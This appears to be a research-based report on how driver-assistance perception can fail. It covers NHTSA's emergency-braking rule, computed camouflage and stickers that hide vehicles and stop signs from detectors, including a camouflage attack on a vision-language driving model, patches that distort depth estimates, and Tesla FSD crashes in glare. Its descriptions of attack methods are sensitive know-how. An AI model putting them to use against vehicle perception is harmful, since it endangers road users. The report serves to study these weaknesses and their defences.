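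The rule also does not test for the conditions in the trailer crashes. Its vehicle tests use only a car ahead that faces the same way, so they do not require braking for a truck across the road. It tests for false braking only with a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars.

### A deadline that may move to 2031

Congress ordered the rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of 1 September 2029. Carmakers asked for changes, but NHTSA left the rule largely intact that November, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Their trade association sued in January 2025, and the court suspended the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

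On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the delay as settled. The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

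Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, describes carmakers' main objection, that it is unrealistic to expect cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. FenderBender lists two other proposed changes, to the permitted variation in test speeds and to the checks for malfunctions, but neither would affect the dummy's clothing. NHTSA is also asking for comments on technical changes, so testing organisations could still propose a reflective outfit.

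Some current cars have trouble even with the standard dummy. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that three 2024 models each failed at least two of the rule's night scenarios, while a research car with a thermal camera passed them all. A thermal camera detects heat, so reflective strips should affect it less, but the report does not mention a test with such clothing. Teledyne supplied the thermal camera and has an interest in the result.

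## Patterns computed to hide vehicles and signs from detectors

Adversarial camouflage is a pattern designed to hide a vehicle from an object detector, unlike the reflective strips that hide pedestrians from some cars by accident. It covers the bodywork like paint, and a computer adjusts its colours until the detector stops detecting the car. Many of these patterns are garish, so people can easily see the vehicle. Researchers have mostly tested them on research networks. They have also tested attacks on traffic signs against cars that people can buy, and the attacks were much less reliable in those tests.

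### How a computer finds a camouflage

The attacker needs a 3D model of the car and a texture, the flat image that software wraps around the model. A renderer draws the car in a street scene from many angles and distances and in different light, and passes each picture to the detector. In a white-box attack, the software can calculate how a slightly different colour at each visible point of the texture would change the detector's confidence. It then shifts the colours slightly to lower that confidence, renders the car again and repeats this many times.

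Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, write the goal as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

T* = the texture T that minimises E[ L( F( R(T, c) ), y ) ]

Here c is one viewing condition, a combination of angle, distance and light, and R(T, c) is the picture of the car under that condition. F is the detector, and y is the correct answer, a car at this place in the picture. L measures how well the detector's output agrees with y. In R-PGA, L is the confidence score for "car" in the box that best fits the vehicle. E is the average over all the conditions.

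The average matters because a pattern that works from only one position is of little use against a moving camera. But a low average can hide positions from which the car is still detected. Suppose a detector reports cars above a confidence of 0.5. One texture gives confidences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 from three positions, and another gives 0.3 from all three. Both average 0.3, but the detector finds only the first car, from the third position. R-PGA therefore gives extra weight to the conditions in which the car is still easiest to detect.

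Early renderers did not let researchers calculate directly how a change of colour would affect the picture. CAMOU (2019), one of the first vehicle camouflages, therefore trained a second network to imitate the rendering, as Lou and colleagues recount. Later renderers made the direct calculation possible. Another early problem was coverage, since a patch on one door does nothing when the camera sees the other side. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA, 2022) extended the pattern over the whole vehicle, which also helped when something hid part of the car.

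### Better calculations and better light

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in the usual way of computing these patterns. One is that the calculation changes only the points of the texture that are sampled in the car's picture, and these are scattered when the car is far away. A car at 15 metres covers a ninth as many pixels as one at 5 metres. The researchers' software therefore also applies each change to nearby points that the picture skipped.

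The second fault is that the changes needed for different views can conflict. A point on the wing may need to be lighter for the front view and darker for the side view, so the two changes cancel out. The software starts with the changes for the view in which the attack is weakest, then removes any part of the other views' changes that repeats or opposes them. Without either correction, the camouflage reduced the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, an older CNN detector, to 11.8. The first correction alone lowered it to 3.5, the second alone to 8.6, and both together to 2.2.

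Liang and colleagues also tested earlier camouflages on the same simulated Audi. YOLOv3 scored 90.2 with ordinary paint, 52.6 with FCA, 32.2 with a 2023 method called ACTIVE and 13.2 with RAUCA from 2024. Liang and colleagues developed the method that did best in this comparison, but the earlier camouflages rank roughly as one would expect from their dates.

R-PGA addresses a different problem, the gap between simulated and real light. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a vehicle from images as a large set of soft-edged coloured blobs. The original technique stores colour and lighting together, so a highlight becomes part of the paint. R-PGA separates them, and can then show the same paint in bright sun, fog or darkness while it adjusts the pattern. This separation lowered the average AP of six detectors under attack from 12.6 to 6.8.

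Both teams computed their patterns against YOLOv3 and then tested them on other detectors. The table gives AP with ordinary paint and with camouflage.

| | Liang and colleagues | R-PGA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, the attacked detector | 90.2 → 2.2 | 52.5 → 2.3 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 → 22.7 | 74.0 → 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 → 14.6 | 57.1 → 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 → 28.1 | 62.7 → 5.7 |
| DETR / Deformable DETR | 97.6 → 6.3 | 58.8 → 2.1 |
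| PVT | 90.4 → 28.3 | 73.1 → 25.2 |
| Object in the physical test | 1:24 model car | 1:24 model car |

The two columns are not directly comparable. R-PGA's test includes views from straight overhead, where detectors have trouble with any car, so its scores for ordinary paint are lower.

Few of these views resemble what a car's camera records. A camera 1.4 metres above the road sees the middle of a car 10 metres ahead from an elevation of only about 3 degrees. With Liang and colleagues' camouflage, YOLOv3 had an average precision (AP) of 12.5 at an elevation of 0 degrees and found nothing from 15 degrees upwards. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tyres, which the pattern does not cover and which are easier to see from low down. The camouflage was also less effective at low angles in their tests with the model car.

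Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. The camera was at elevations of 30 and 60 degrees, closer to the view from a bridge than from another car. The camouflage reduced YOLOv3's AP from 91.3 to 28.4, a much smaller proportional drop than in simulation. It worked best in normal light, where AP fell to 18.5, and worst in low light, where AP was 36.4.

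### Vehicles that match the scene

A pattern can also resemble the surroundings, as animal camouflage does. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. One version copies the area right around the vehicle. A moving car would need constant repainting to keep matching, so a second version copies something common in that kind of scene, such as the sky for an aircraft or water for a boat. The training rewards a match with the scene and low detector confidence, while preserving the vehicle's visible structure.

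On 400 photographs from COCO, a large public collection, the two versions together reduced the AP of Faster R-CNN from 85.6 to 15.8 and that of ViTDet, a detector built on a transformer, from 91.4 to 15.9. Adding noise or a patch to the vehicle instead left Faster R-CNN above 72. Camouflage computed against Faster R-CNN also worked on other detectors, reducing ViTDet's AP to 40.0 and YOLOv8's from 90.7 to 39.0. Fang and colleagues also used language models that process images to judge whether a vehicle was present, and camouflage reduced the models' accuracy from 87.5% to 31.8%.

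These results bear on Tesla's account of the Williston crash, in which a white trailer blended into a bright sky. They confirm that repainting a vehicle to match its surroundings can hide it from modern detectors. But the generator also adjusted each vehicle to deceive the detector, which nobody did to the trailer, so the figures don't measure how often detectors would miss a plain white vehicle.

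Fang and colleagues also showed people the pictures and asked which method's repainted vehicle best matched the reference area. In the version based on the type of scene, people chose the team's own method 85.3% of the time. This measures how well the styles match, not whether a driver would overlook the vehicle.

In a physical test, the team projected the camouflage onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone, and detection confidence fell clearly. But the method edits one photograph at a time and does not model the vehicle's 3D shape, so it does not produce a single paint scheme that works from every side.

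### Hiding a car from several cameras

Many newer driving systems combine images from cameras around the car into one map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. Each cell of the map contains numbers that describe what the cameras recorded there, and later layers use the map to place three-dimensional boxes around vehicles. BEVFormer, a widely used research model of this kind, builds the map with a transformer.

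Camouflage patterns made for ordinary detectors have little effect on BEVFormer. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier camouflages, including FCA and RAUCA, on a simulated Audi. BEVFormer's average precision was 61.8 with ordinary paint and between 55.9 and 59.3 with the camouflages. The patterns were not recomputed for BEVFormer, so the result shows how well they transfer, not how well the same methods would work if aimed at it directly.

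Their own method targets the map. The software computes the map with and without the car in the scene, then changes the texture to make the two maps more alike. Comparing the whole maps had almost no effect, leaving AP at 61.2, because the car takes up only about 3% of the map and irrelevant differences elsewhere dominated the calculation. Comparing only the area around the car lowered AP to 19.1. AP also fell for four other versions of BEVFormer, from 72.1 to 28.5 in one but only from 51.4 to 38.1 in the smallest.

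Lyu and colleagues then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and recorded it with six cameras on a purpose-built platform. They counted an attempt as successful when a model detected the car in normal paint but not in camouflage. The pattern succeeded in 49.6% of attempts against BEVFormer, the model used to compute it, and in an average of 51.2% against three models that were not used to compute it.

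This is stronger evidence than a test on a toy, but the models still detected the camouflaged car about half the time. A car on the road has many chances to detect the vehicle ahead. If each image gave it an independent 50% chance, it would miss the camouflaged vehicle in ten images in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. But successive images are similar, and a pattern that works from one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes, so the true chance of ten misses in a row is higher.

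A production car may also have radar, which should easily track a camouflaged car moving along the road but may filter out a parked one, as it does other stationary objects.

### Driving models that answer in words

A vision-language model can also advise a car on what to do next. Its output is a sentence, so an attacker can't just lower the confidence score for "car". *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the stages that turn the image into numbers for the language model. The attack changes a vehicle's texture until those numbers differ as much as possible from the ones for a normally painted car. These stages don't use the question, so the same camouflage can affect answers to many questions.

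Kong and colleagues tested the attack on Dolphins, a research model for driving. It succeeded in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks, so the model's advice on how to drive went wrong more often than its description of the scene. A random texture never succeeded by this measure, but it changed the wording of the answers considerably. That is a reason to distrust scores that only compare wording, which the study also reports.

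The attack's success rate fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers those 5 metres in about a third of a second. All the tests took place in simulation, with the camera tilted down at least 22.5 degrees. Kong and colleagues write that the attack "still primarily succeeds in white-box settings". The attack shows that a model able to reason in language still has the weaknesses of its image encoder, but it is weak evidence of danger on the road.

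### Texture, shape and transformers

Camouflage hides a car from a detector without changing the car's outline. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard CNN, chose it 22% of the time.

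Training can change a network's preference for texture over shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on images whose textures they replaced with the styles of paintings, and it then classified images by shape 81% of the time. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced much of the bias to how engineers prepare training images. Random cropping strengthened it, while distorting the colours or adding blur weakened it.

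In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion that these networks favour texture. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two contradictory cues does not show how much it relies on either one. They removed shape, texture and colour information separately and measured the loss in accuracy. By this test, CNNs relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of an object's form rather than its complete outline.

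The camouflage results suggest that detectors rely on local shape more than they suggest a simple preference for texture. A tyre is a small part with a distinctive shape, and uncovered tyres helped YOLOv3 find the car. If unfamiliar paint were enough to hide a vehicle, the random texture should have fooled Dolphins at least sometimes, and the older camouflages should have worked better on BEVFormer. A successful pattern probably has to add misleading edges and patches that the particular network responds to. None of these studies separated the two explanations, for example by computing one camouflage without sharp edges and another without fine texture.

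Transformers can come closer to the human preference for shape over texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that its largest model chose shape 87% of the time. But camouflage can still fool transformers, as ViTDet's fall to 15.9 shows.

Patterns computed on a CNN seem to transfer less well to some transformers. PVT, which encodes the image with a transformer, kept an AP above 25 in both studies in the table. DETR did much worse, but its usual version first passes the image through a CNN. Lou and colleagues also tried their pattern on GLIP and DINO, which are more capable detectors. GLIP's score fell from 93.9 to 67.5 and DINO's from 89.9 to 74.2, so both still found most of the cars. Their training data may explain this as well as their design does, and a pattern computed directly against them would probably lower their scores further.

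### From stop-sign stickers to cars on sale

Signs are a more practical target than vehicles, because someone who camouflages a car risks having another car run into it, while a sticker on a sign endangers other people. The best-known example is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), in which black and white stickers on a stop sign made a CNN classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames tested from a moving car.

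The network in that experiment was a classifier that only had to name the sign in a picture already cropped to it, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Song, Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) extended the attack to the detector YOLOv2. Outdoors, the detector missed a stop sign with stickers in 63.5% of frames.

Fooling a detector in single frames is weak evidence that a car will fail to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran well-known stop-sign attacks against a complete driving system, including tracking and control, and none made the vehicle drive through the sign. One reason was that the attackers had optimised their patterns for a mix of sign sizes that did not match what a camera records on approach. Wang, Luo and colleagues corrected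 this and accounted for the vehicle's motion, and their own attack did cause stop-sign violations.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks from academic research on the sign readers of cars on sale, in a study presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems. But the same attacks often failed on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested.

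They identify sign memory as one likely reason, since a single detection is enough for the car to remember a real sign. The 2018 results illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to detect the sign. Stickers that work in 84.8% of frames would hide the sign all ten times with a probability of

0.848¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. At 63.5%, the probability is about 1%. Real frames are not independent, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect. Wang, Xie and colleagues built the memory into new measures of success, and some conclusions of earlier papers no longer held when they applied them.

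A low average success rate does not mean that every model is safe. The 100% results show that some systems are vulnerable, and an attacker can buy or rent the same car and try patterns until one works. Comparable evidence is missing for whole-vehicle camouflage because none of the five studies described above tested a production car's own perception system.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

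The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. Lyu and colleagues tried it with 500 samples of their camouflaged car. The table shows AP for five versions of BEVFormer, and the last column gives the share of the lost AP that the training recovered.

| Version | Ordinary paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after training | Loss recovered |
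|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.8 | 19.1 | 61.5 | 99% |
| Small | 72.1 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 44% |
| Tiny | 51.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 26% |
| Base, with segmentation | 75.0 | 32.9 | 68.3 | 84% |
| Small, with segmentation | 63.4 | 33.1 | 59.9 | 88% |

The base version recovered almost completely, while the tiny one hardly improved. Lyu and colleagues changed the camera setup between training and testing but used camouflage from the same attack in both. The models may therefore have learned to recognise this particular pattern, and an attacker could compute a new one against the retrained network. A harder test would measure AP again with such a new pattern.

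The comparison also lacks a score for normally painted cars after the training, so it does not show whether the training made the detector worse at finding them. In other work, such training has substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CNN on small photographs that they had altered very slightly to mislead it. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. That network classified small images and the attack could change every pixel, so a car's detector might lose less accuracy or more. Even a much smaller loss would be hard to justify if it meant missing ordinary cars every day to guard against a rare attack.

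Training for shape did not have this drawback in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network on both ordinary and restyled images and used it in a Faster R-CNN detector, whose AP on a standard set of everyday photographs rose from 70.7 to 75.1. The network was also more accurate under many kinds of image distortion, such as noise. But those distortions were not computed to deceive it, so the experiment does not show whether the same training would help against adversarial camouflage.

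## Patches and everyday objects that shift the estimated distance

A car can detect the vehicle ahead and still hit it if the software overestimates its distance. Researchers have caused such errors in depth networks with a printed patch on a car, a texture over its whole body, and ordinary objects placed elsewhere in the scene. In one experiment, a patch covering a ninth of a car's rear shifted the estimated distance of most of the car. Depth networks, like object detectors, judge each part of an image partly from its surroundings.

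### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it in small steps. The detector, a strong version of Faster R-CNN, missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions, the elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup or a book it had previously found, and in one, to change a chair's label to couch.

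They then repeated the test on 29 images, counting a position as affected if the new boxes for the original objects overlapped with the old ones by less than 50% on average. This happened in 20.6% of positions. Leaving out every position where the pasted object covered any of the original detections lowered the figure to 4.5%, so most, but not all, of the effect came from covering other objects.

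Another experiment showed that an object's surroundings can change its label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed wrong when the researchers blanked everything outside the detection box, but it became correct when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog".

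Cut-out objects have unnaturally sharp edges, which may exaggerate the problem. Unfamiliar combinations such as elephants and books could also contribute, but copying an object to another place in its own photograph had similar effects.

Newer detectors still depend on context. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on photographs of usual combinations of objects, such as a skateboard with a person, and unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the unusual combinations. Co-DINO, a transformer detector, had the smallest gap, at 5.4 points. Larger models had a smaller gap but still had one, and more training data did not reduce it.

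In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the background behind single objects with other natural scenes. Missed detections rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, 159% for YOLO26, 184% for RF-DETR and 227% for Faster R-CNN. Lowering the confidence threshold would probably recover few of these objects, because the detectors mostly failed to propose a box. The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, so the editing was not the only cause.

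These experiments confirm that detectors with transformers still rely on an object's surroundings. But neither study moved a pasted object through a scene, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, so they do not show how often an added object would make a current detector miss nearby objects.

### Why a local change spreads

A single 3 × 3 filter covers nine pixels, but each further layer combines neighbouring outputs from the layer before. After ten such layers, one output value depends on an area of 21 × 21 pixels. Most networks also shrink the feature map. After five halvings, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the original image, so one more 3 × 3 layer widens the area by 64 pixels. A transformer covers the whole image from its first layer.

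A depth network needs a wide view of the scene because a few pixels of grey asphalt look much the same at 10 metres as at 40. To estimate distance, it has to infer the layout of the road, the horizon and the surrounding objects. A change in one part of the image can alter that inferred layout and shift the estimated distance of objects elsewhere.

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this influence in Monodepth2, a successor to the MonoDepth network that missed the pasted fridge. They calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the estimated distance of a chosen object. The pavement and the trees along the horizon mattered most for a road sign, while the road and a building at the side mattered most for a car. This fits the earlier finding that depth networks rely on vertical position, because a network has to locate the ground and the horizon to use that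 cue.

### A patch on the back of a car

The first attacks on depth networks altered the image file. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) made a network estimate that a car 20 metres away was 80 metres away. To do this on the road, an attacker would have to alter the image after it left the camera and before it reached the network. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) used printed patches in real scenes, but designed them to cause errors only in the area around the patch.

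In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) used a white-box attack to design a patch to increase the estimated distance of every part of a car. They pasted a picture of the car into random street scenes, varied the picture's size and brightness, and adjusted the patch while keeping it small and making it resemble dirt or rust.

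With the car 7 metres away, the patch covered only 11% of its rear but changed Monodepth2's distance estimate by 16.8 metres on average, and by at least 10 metres for 65% of the car's pixels. When the researchers optimised a patch to affect only the area it covered, that share fell to between 16% and 23%. How far the error spreads beyond the patch therefore depends heavily on what the attacker optimises for, and an accidental stain would be unlikely to have the same effect.

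The team then put a patch on a real car, filmed it on three drives and ran the depth network on the video. The network's mean error was 7.8 metres with the patch and 0.6 metres without it. They also converted the depth maps into lidar-like 3D points and ran a 3D object detector on them. The detector found the unpatched car in 90.7% of frames and the patched car in 5.2%, so a distance error can lead to a missed detection.

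Other researchers have since reported larger errors. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) reports an average error of 18 metres with a patch of the same relative size, affecting over 98% of the target. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from the depth map.

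### A texture for any vehicle and weather

*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to the whole vehicle, as earlier camouflage against detectors had done, by repeating a small pattern over the bodywork. The method, 3D²Fool, does not depend on the shape of a particular model of car. While computing the pattern, the software rotated and cropped it and added simulated glare, shadow, rain and fog.

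In simulation, the texture changed Monodepth2's estimates by an average of 12.8 metres for cars, 14.1 for trucks, 15.1 for buses and 8.4 for pedestrians. A random colour texture on cars caused an error of 3.1 metres, so unfamiliar paint explains only part of the effect. The attack was less than 4% weaker in sun and rain than in cloudy weather. Fog strengthened it, but Monodepth2 performs worse in fog even without an attack.

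Zheng, Lin and colleagues also tested earlier patches by covering the whole car with them. Cheng and colleagues' patch caused an error of only 5.6 metres when used this way. However, they had designed it for one place on a car's rear, so this result does not show that the patch is weak in its intended use.

The physical test used 300 phone pictures of 1:24 model cars, and the error was about 10 metres both indoors and outdoors. The phone was presumably much less than 10 metres from the car, so the figure is an error in the network's output rather than a real distance. A model car also cannot reproduce the curves, dirt and reflections of a full-size one.

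### Ordinary objects in the scene

*π-Jack* changes the estimated distance of a chosen target using everyday objects, such as ladders and rubbish bins, rather than a computed pattern. Zheng, Hu and colleagues inserted 3D models of these objects into street photographs and searched for the arrangements that changed the estimate most. The search is black-box, using only the depth maps that the network outputs.

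The added object can make the target seem nearer or farther away than it is. If the object's lines or texture resemble the target's, the network may estimate similar distances for both, as if they were connected. If the object hides part of the target, the network may lack the information it needs to estimate the distance. In one real scene, a sign covered the base of a tree, and the network placed the tree farther away. The search does not control the direction of the error. Underestimating the distance could cause needless braking, and overestimating it could lead to a collision.

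The table compares the three attacks. "Affected area" is the share of the target whose estimated distance changed by at least 10 metres.

| | Patch | Whole-vehicle texture | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, Monodepth2 | 16.8 m | 12.8 m | 14.8 m |
| Mean error, Depthhints | 15.2 m | 10.3 m | 12.8 m |
| Mean error, Manydepth | 6.3 m | 6.8 m | 11.3 m |
| Affected area, Monodepth2 | 65% | 50% | Not reported |
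| Real-world test | Full-size car on three drives | 1:24 model cars | 200 scenes at test sites and closed roads |
| Mean error in that test | 7.8 m | 10.2 m outdoors, 10.7 m indoors | 10.1 m |

The figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the targets and distances differ. *π-Jack*'s average includes trees and buildings, whose estimated distances were easier to shift than those of vehicles. In the composited scenes, the median error was 19.7 metres for trees and 11.2 metres for vehicles. The effect also shrank as the added object moved away from the camera, with a median error of about 3 metres when the object was 40 metres away.

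The software selected all these arrangements for their effect, so the errors don't show how often a bin or ladder that happened to be left by the road would disturb a depth network's estimates.

### What a 10-metre error means for braking

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a deceleration a needs v² / 2a to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 7 metres per second squared, that is

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m

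Suppose a stationary obstacle is 25 metres away but the network estimates 35, an error close to *π-Jack*'s average in real scenes. The car needs 29 metres to stop, so it is already about 4 metres too close. A system that brakes as late as possible would still wait another 6 metres, until the estimated distance fell to 29 metres and the true distance to 19, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 43 km/h. With correct distances, it would have started braking 29 metres away and just stopped in time.

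If the reported distance is too long by e metres, the speed at impact is

√(2ae)

The impact speed doesn't depend on the car's original speed, as long as the error is shorter than the stopping distance. The 7.8-metre error from Cheng and colleagues' drives would lead to an impact at about 38 km/h. Even a 3-metre error would lead to one at 23 km/h, and their patch caused a larger error than that at every simulated distance from 7 to 35 metres.

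The calculation assumes a constant error, immediate full braking, and no help from the driver or another sensor. A system that starts braking more than 10 metres early would still stop in time. One that measures time to collision from how fast the object grows in the image would not need the distance. But a system that divides the reported distance by the true closing speed would get 1.75 seconds in this example instead of 1.25.

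### No test on a complete production car

None of the three attacks has been shown to make a complete production car brake late or crash. Cheng and colleagues used a real target car, but the network only processed recorded video. Zheng, Hu and colleagues used an Audi Q7's factory-installed camera but tested research networks, not Audi's driving software.

To measure the effect on driving, the researchers ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. With no other traffic, the objects led to improper lane changes at a rate of 63.4%, abrupt braking at 55.0% and collisions at 23.9%. With traffic, the collision rate was 42.4%. All of these rates were zero without the attack. The researchers did not test a real autonomous vehicle because of cost and safety concerns.

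Several attack papers cite Tesla as a reason for concern. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) states that Tesla uses monocular depth estimation in its production vehicles. Zheng, Hu and colleagues go further and argue that most commercial vision-based systems should be vulnerable, a reasonable suspicion that they did not test. The three main studies did not test Tesla's networks. Monodepth2, Depthhints and Manydepth are CNNs from 2019 to 2021, while Tesla introduced its occupancy network in 2022.

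### Training on attacked images

Simple image filters offer little protection. Cheng and colleagues tried compression, fewer colour levels, blur, added noise and a network that reconstructs the image. Only blur brought the error below 5 metres, but it also made the estimates for ordinary cars much worse.

Adversarial training is harder for depth networks that learn from video, because the training images have no measured distances to serve as correct answers. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) proposes a method for such networks. According to Zheng, Hu and colleagues, it inserts the adversarial object into only the later of two consecutive frames and trains the network to keep its depth estimates consistent between them. If both frames contained the object, the network could learn an answer that is consistent but wrong.

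Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested this method and conventional adversarial training against *π-Jack*. Conventional training, with 100 inserted objects, reduced the mean error by 0.9 to 1.9 metres, depending on the network. The newer method reduced it by 2.4 to 2.9 metres, but left errors of 8.7 to 12.3 metres. The researchers suggest that there were too few training examples to cover all the ways an object can mislead the network.

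Hardening a depth network against patches can also make its estimates worse on ordinary images. *Shape-Varying Patches* reports that its patches had less effect on a hardened network, but that this network made considerable errors on unaltered images. This assessment comes from the researchers who designed the attack, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Training on varied weather may help even if the training data includes no attacked images. Robustdepth, which was trained on simulated bad weather, had an error of only 2.2 metres under the 3D²Fool texture, and the texture affected 3% of the vehicle's area. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute this result to the training, but they did not compare otherwise identical networks with and without it.

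### Checking successive frames

Smoothing the estimates over time would not remove these errors, because the patch on the real car kept working through continuous drives. Manydepth combines several frames and had the smallest errors of the three networks in the table. But the 3D detector missed the patched car in 98% of the scenes when it used Manydepth's output, compared with 95% for Monodepth2. The researchers had pasted the car into these scenes, so Manydepth may have had little realistic movement to use.

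A more specific check would compare the change in estimated distance with the object's growth in the image. Suppose a car drives from 40 to 20 metres away from a stationary obstacle, so the obstacle's apparent size doubles. If the network always adds 10 metres, it estimates 50 and then 30 metres, which would make the obstacle appear only 1.67 times as large. This mismatch reveals the error even if the obstacle's true size is unknown.

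This check would miss an error that multiplies every distance by the same factor. If the network reported 60 and then 30 metres when the true distances were 40 and 20, the expected growth would still be correct. The car could detect the error by comparing the 30-metre drop in reported distance with the 20 metres it had driven, but only if the obstacle was known to be stationary. The three attack studies tested neither check, so it is unclear how well either would work with noisy measurements.

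### Adding other sensors

A second camera is not a complete defence, because attackers can also target stereo matching. A repeated pattern is a simple way to cause false matches. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the images. If its pattern repeats every 5 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels fits equally well and gives a distance of 30 metres.

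*DepthVanish* (2025) computed a patch using one stereo network and inserted it into recorded driving images, where the patch also strongly affected four other networks. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports errors in both simulation and real-world tests.

A printed pattern or a misleading perspective should not affect radar or lidar the way it affects a camera. Zheng, Hu and colleagues suggest combining these sensors with cameras, but did not test this. Radar would help most with a moving car ahead, while lidar could also measure the distance to a stationary obstacle. The software would still have to match each measurement to the right object and decide which sensor to trust when, for example, the distance is 35 metres according to the camera and 25 according to the lidar.

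## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Glare, fog and airborne dust can hide even an ordinary car or pedestrian from a camera. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in these conditions involving Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA is mainly examining whether FSD warns the driver in time when its camera images become too poor to drive by. The investigation has also revived the dispute over Tesla's 2021 decision to remove radar.

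### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four such reports about Teslas led it to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, the first stage of the investigation. In each crash, the car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists one crash that killed a pedestrian and another with a reported injury. The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*. That crash involved a 2021 Model Y, and the other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

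| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Model Y kills a pedestrian in Rimrock |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report on the fatal crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to the software that detects poor visibility |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031, with four crashes and about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA raises the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars |
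| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Deadline for 16 of the answers |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for the other eight |

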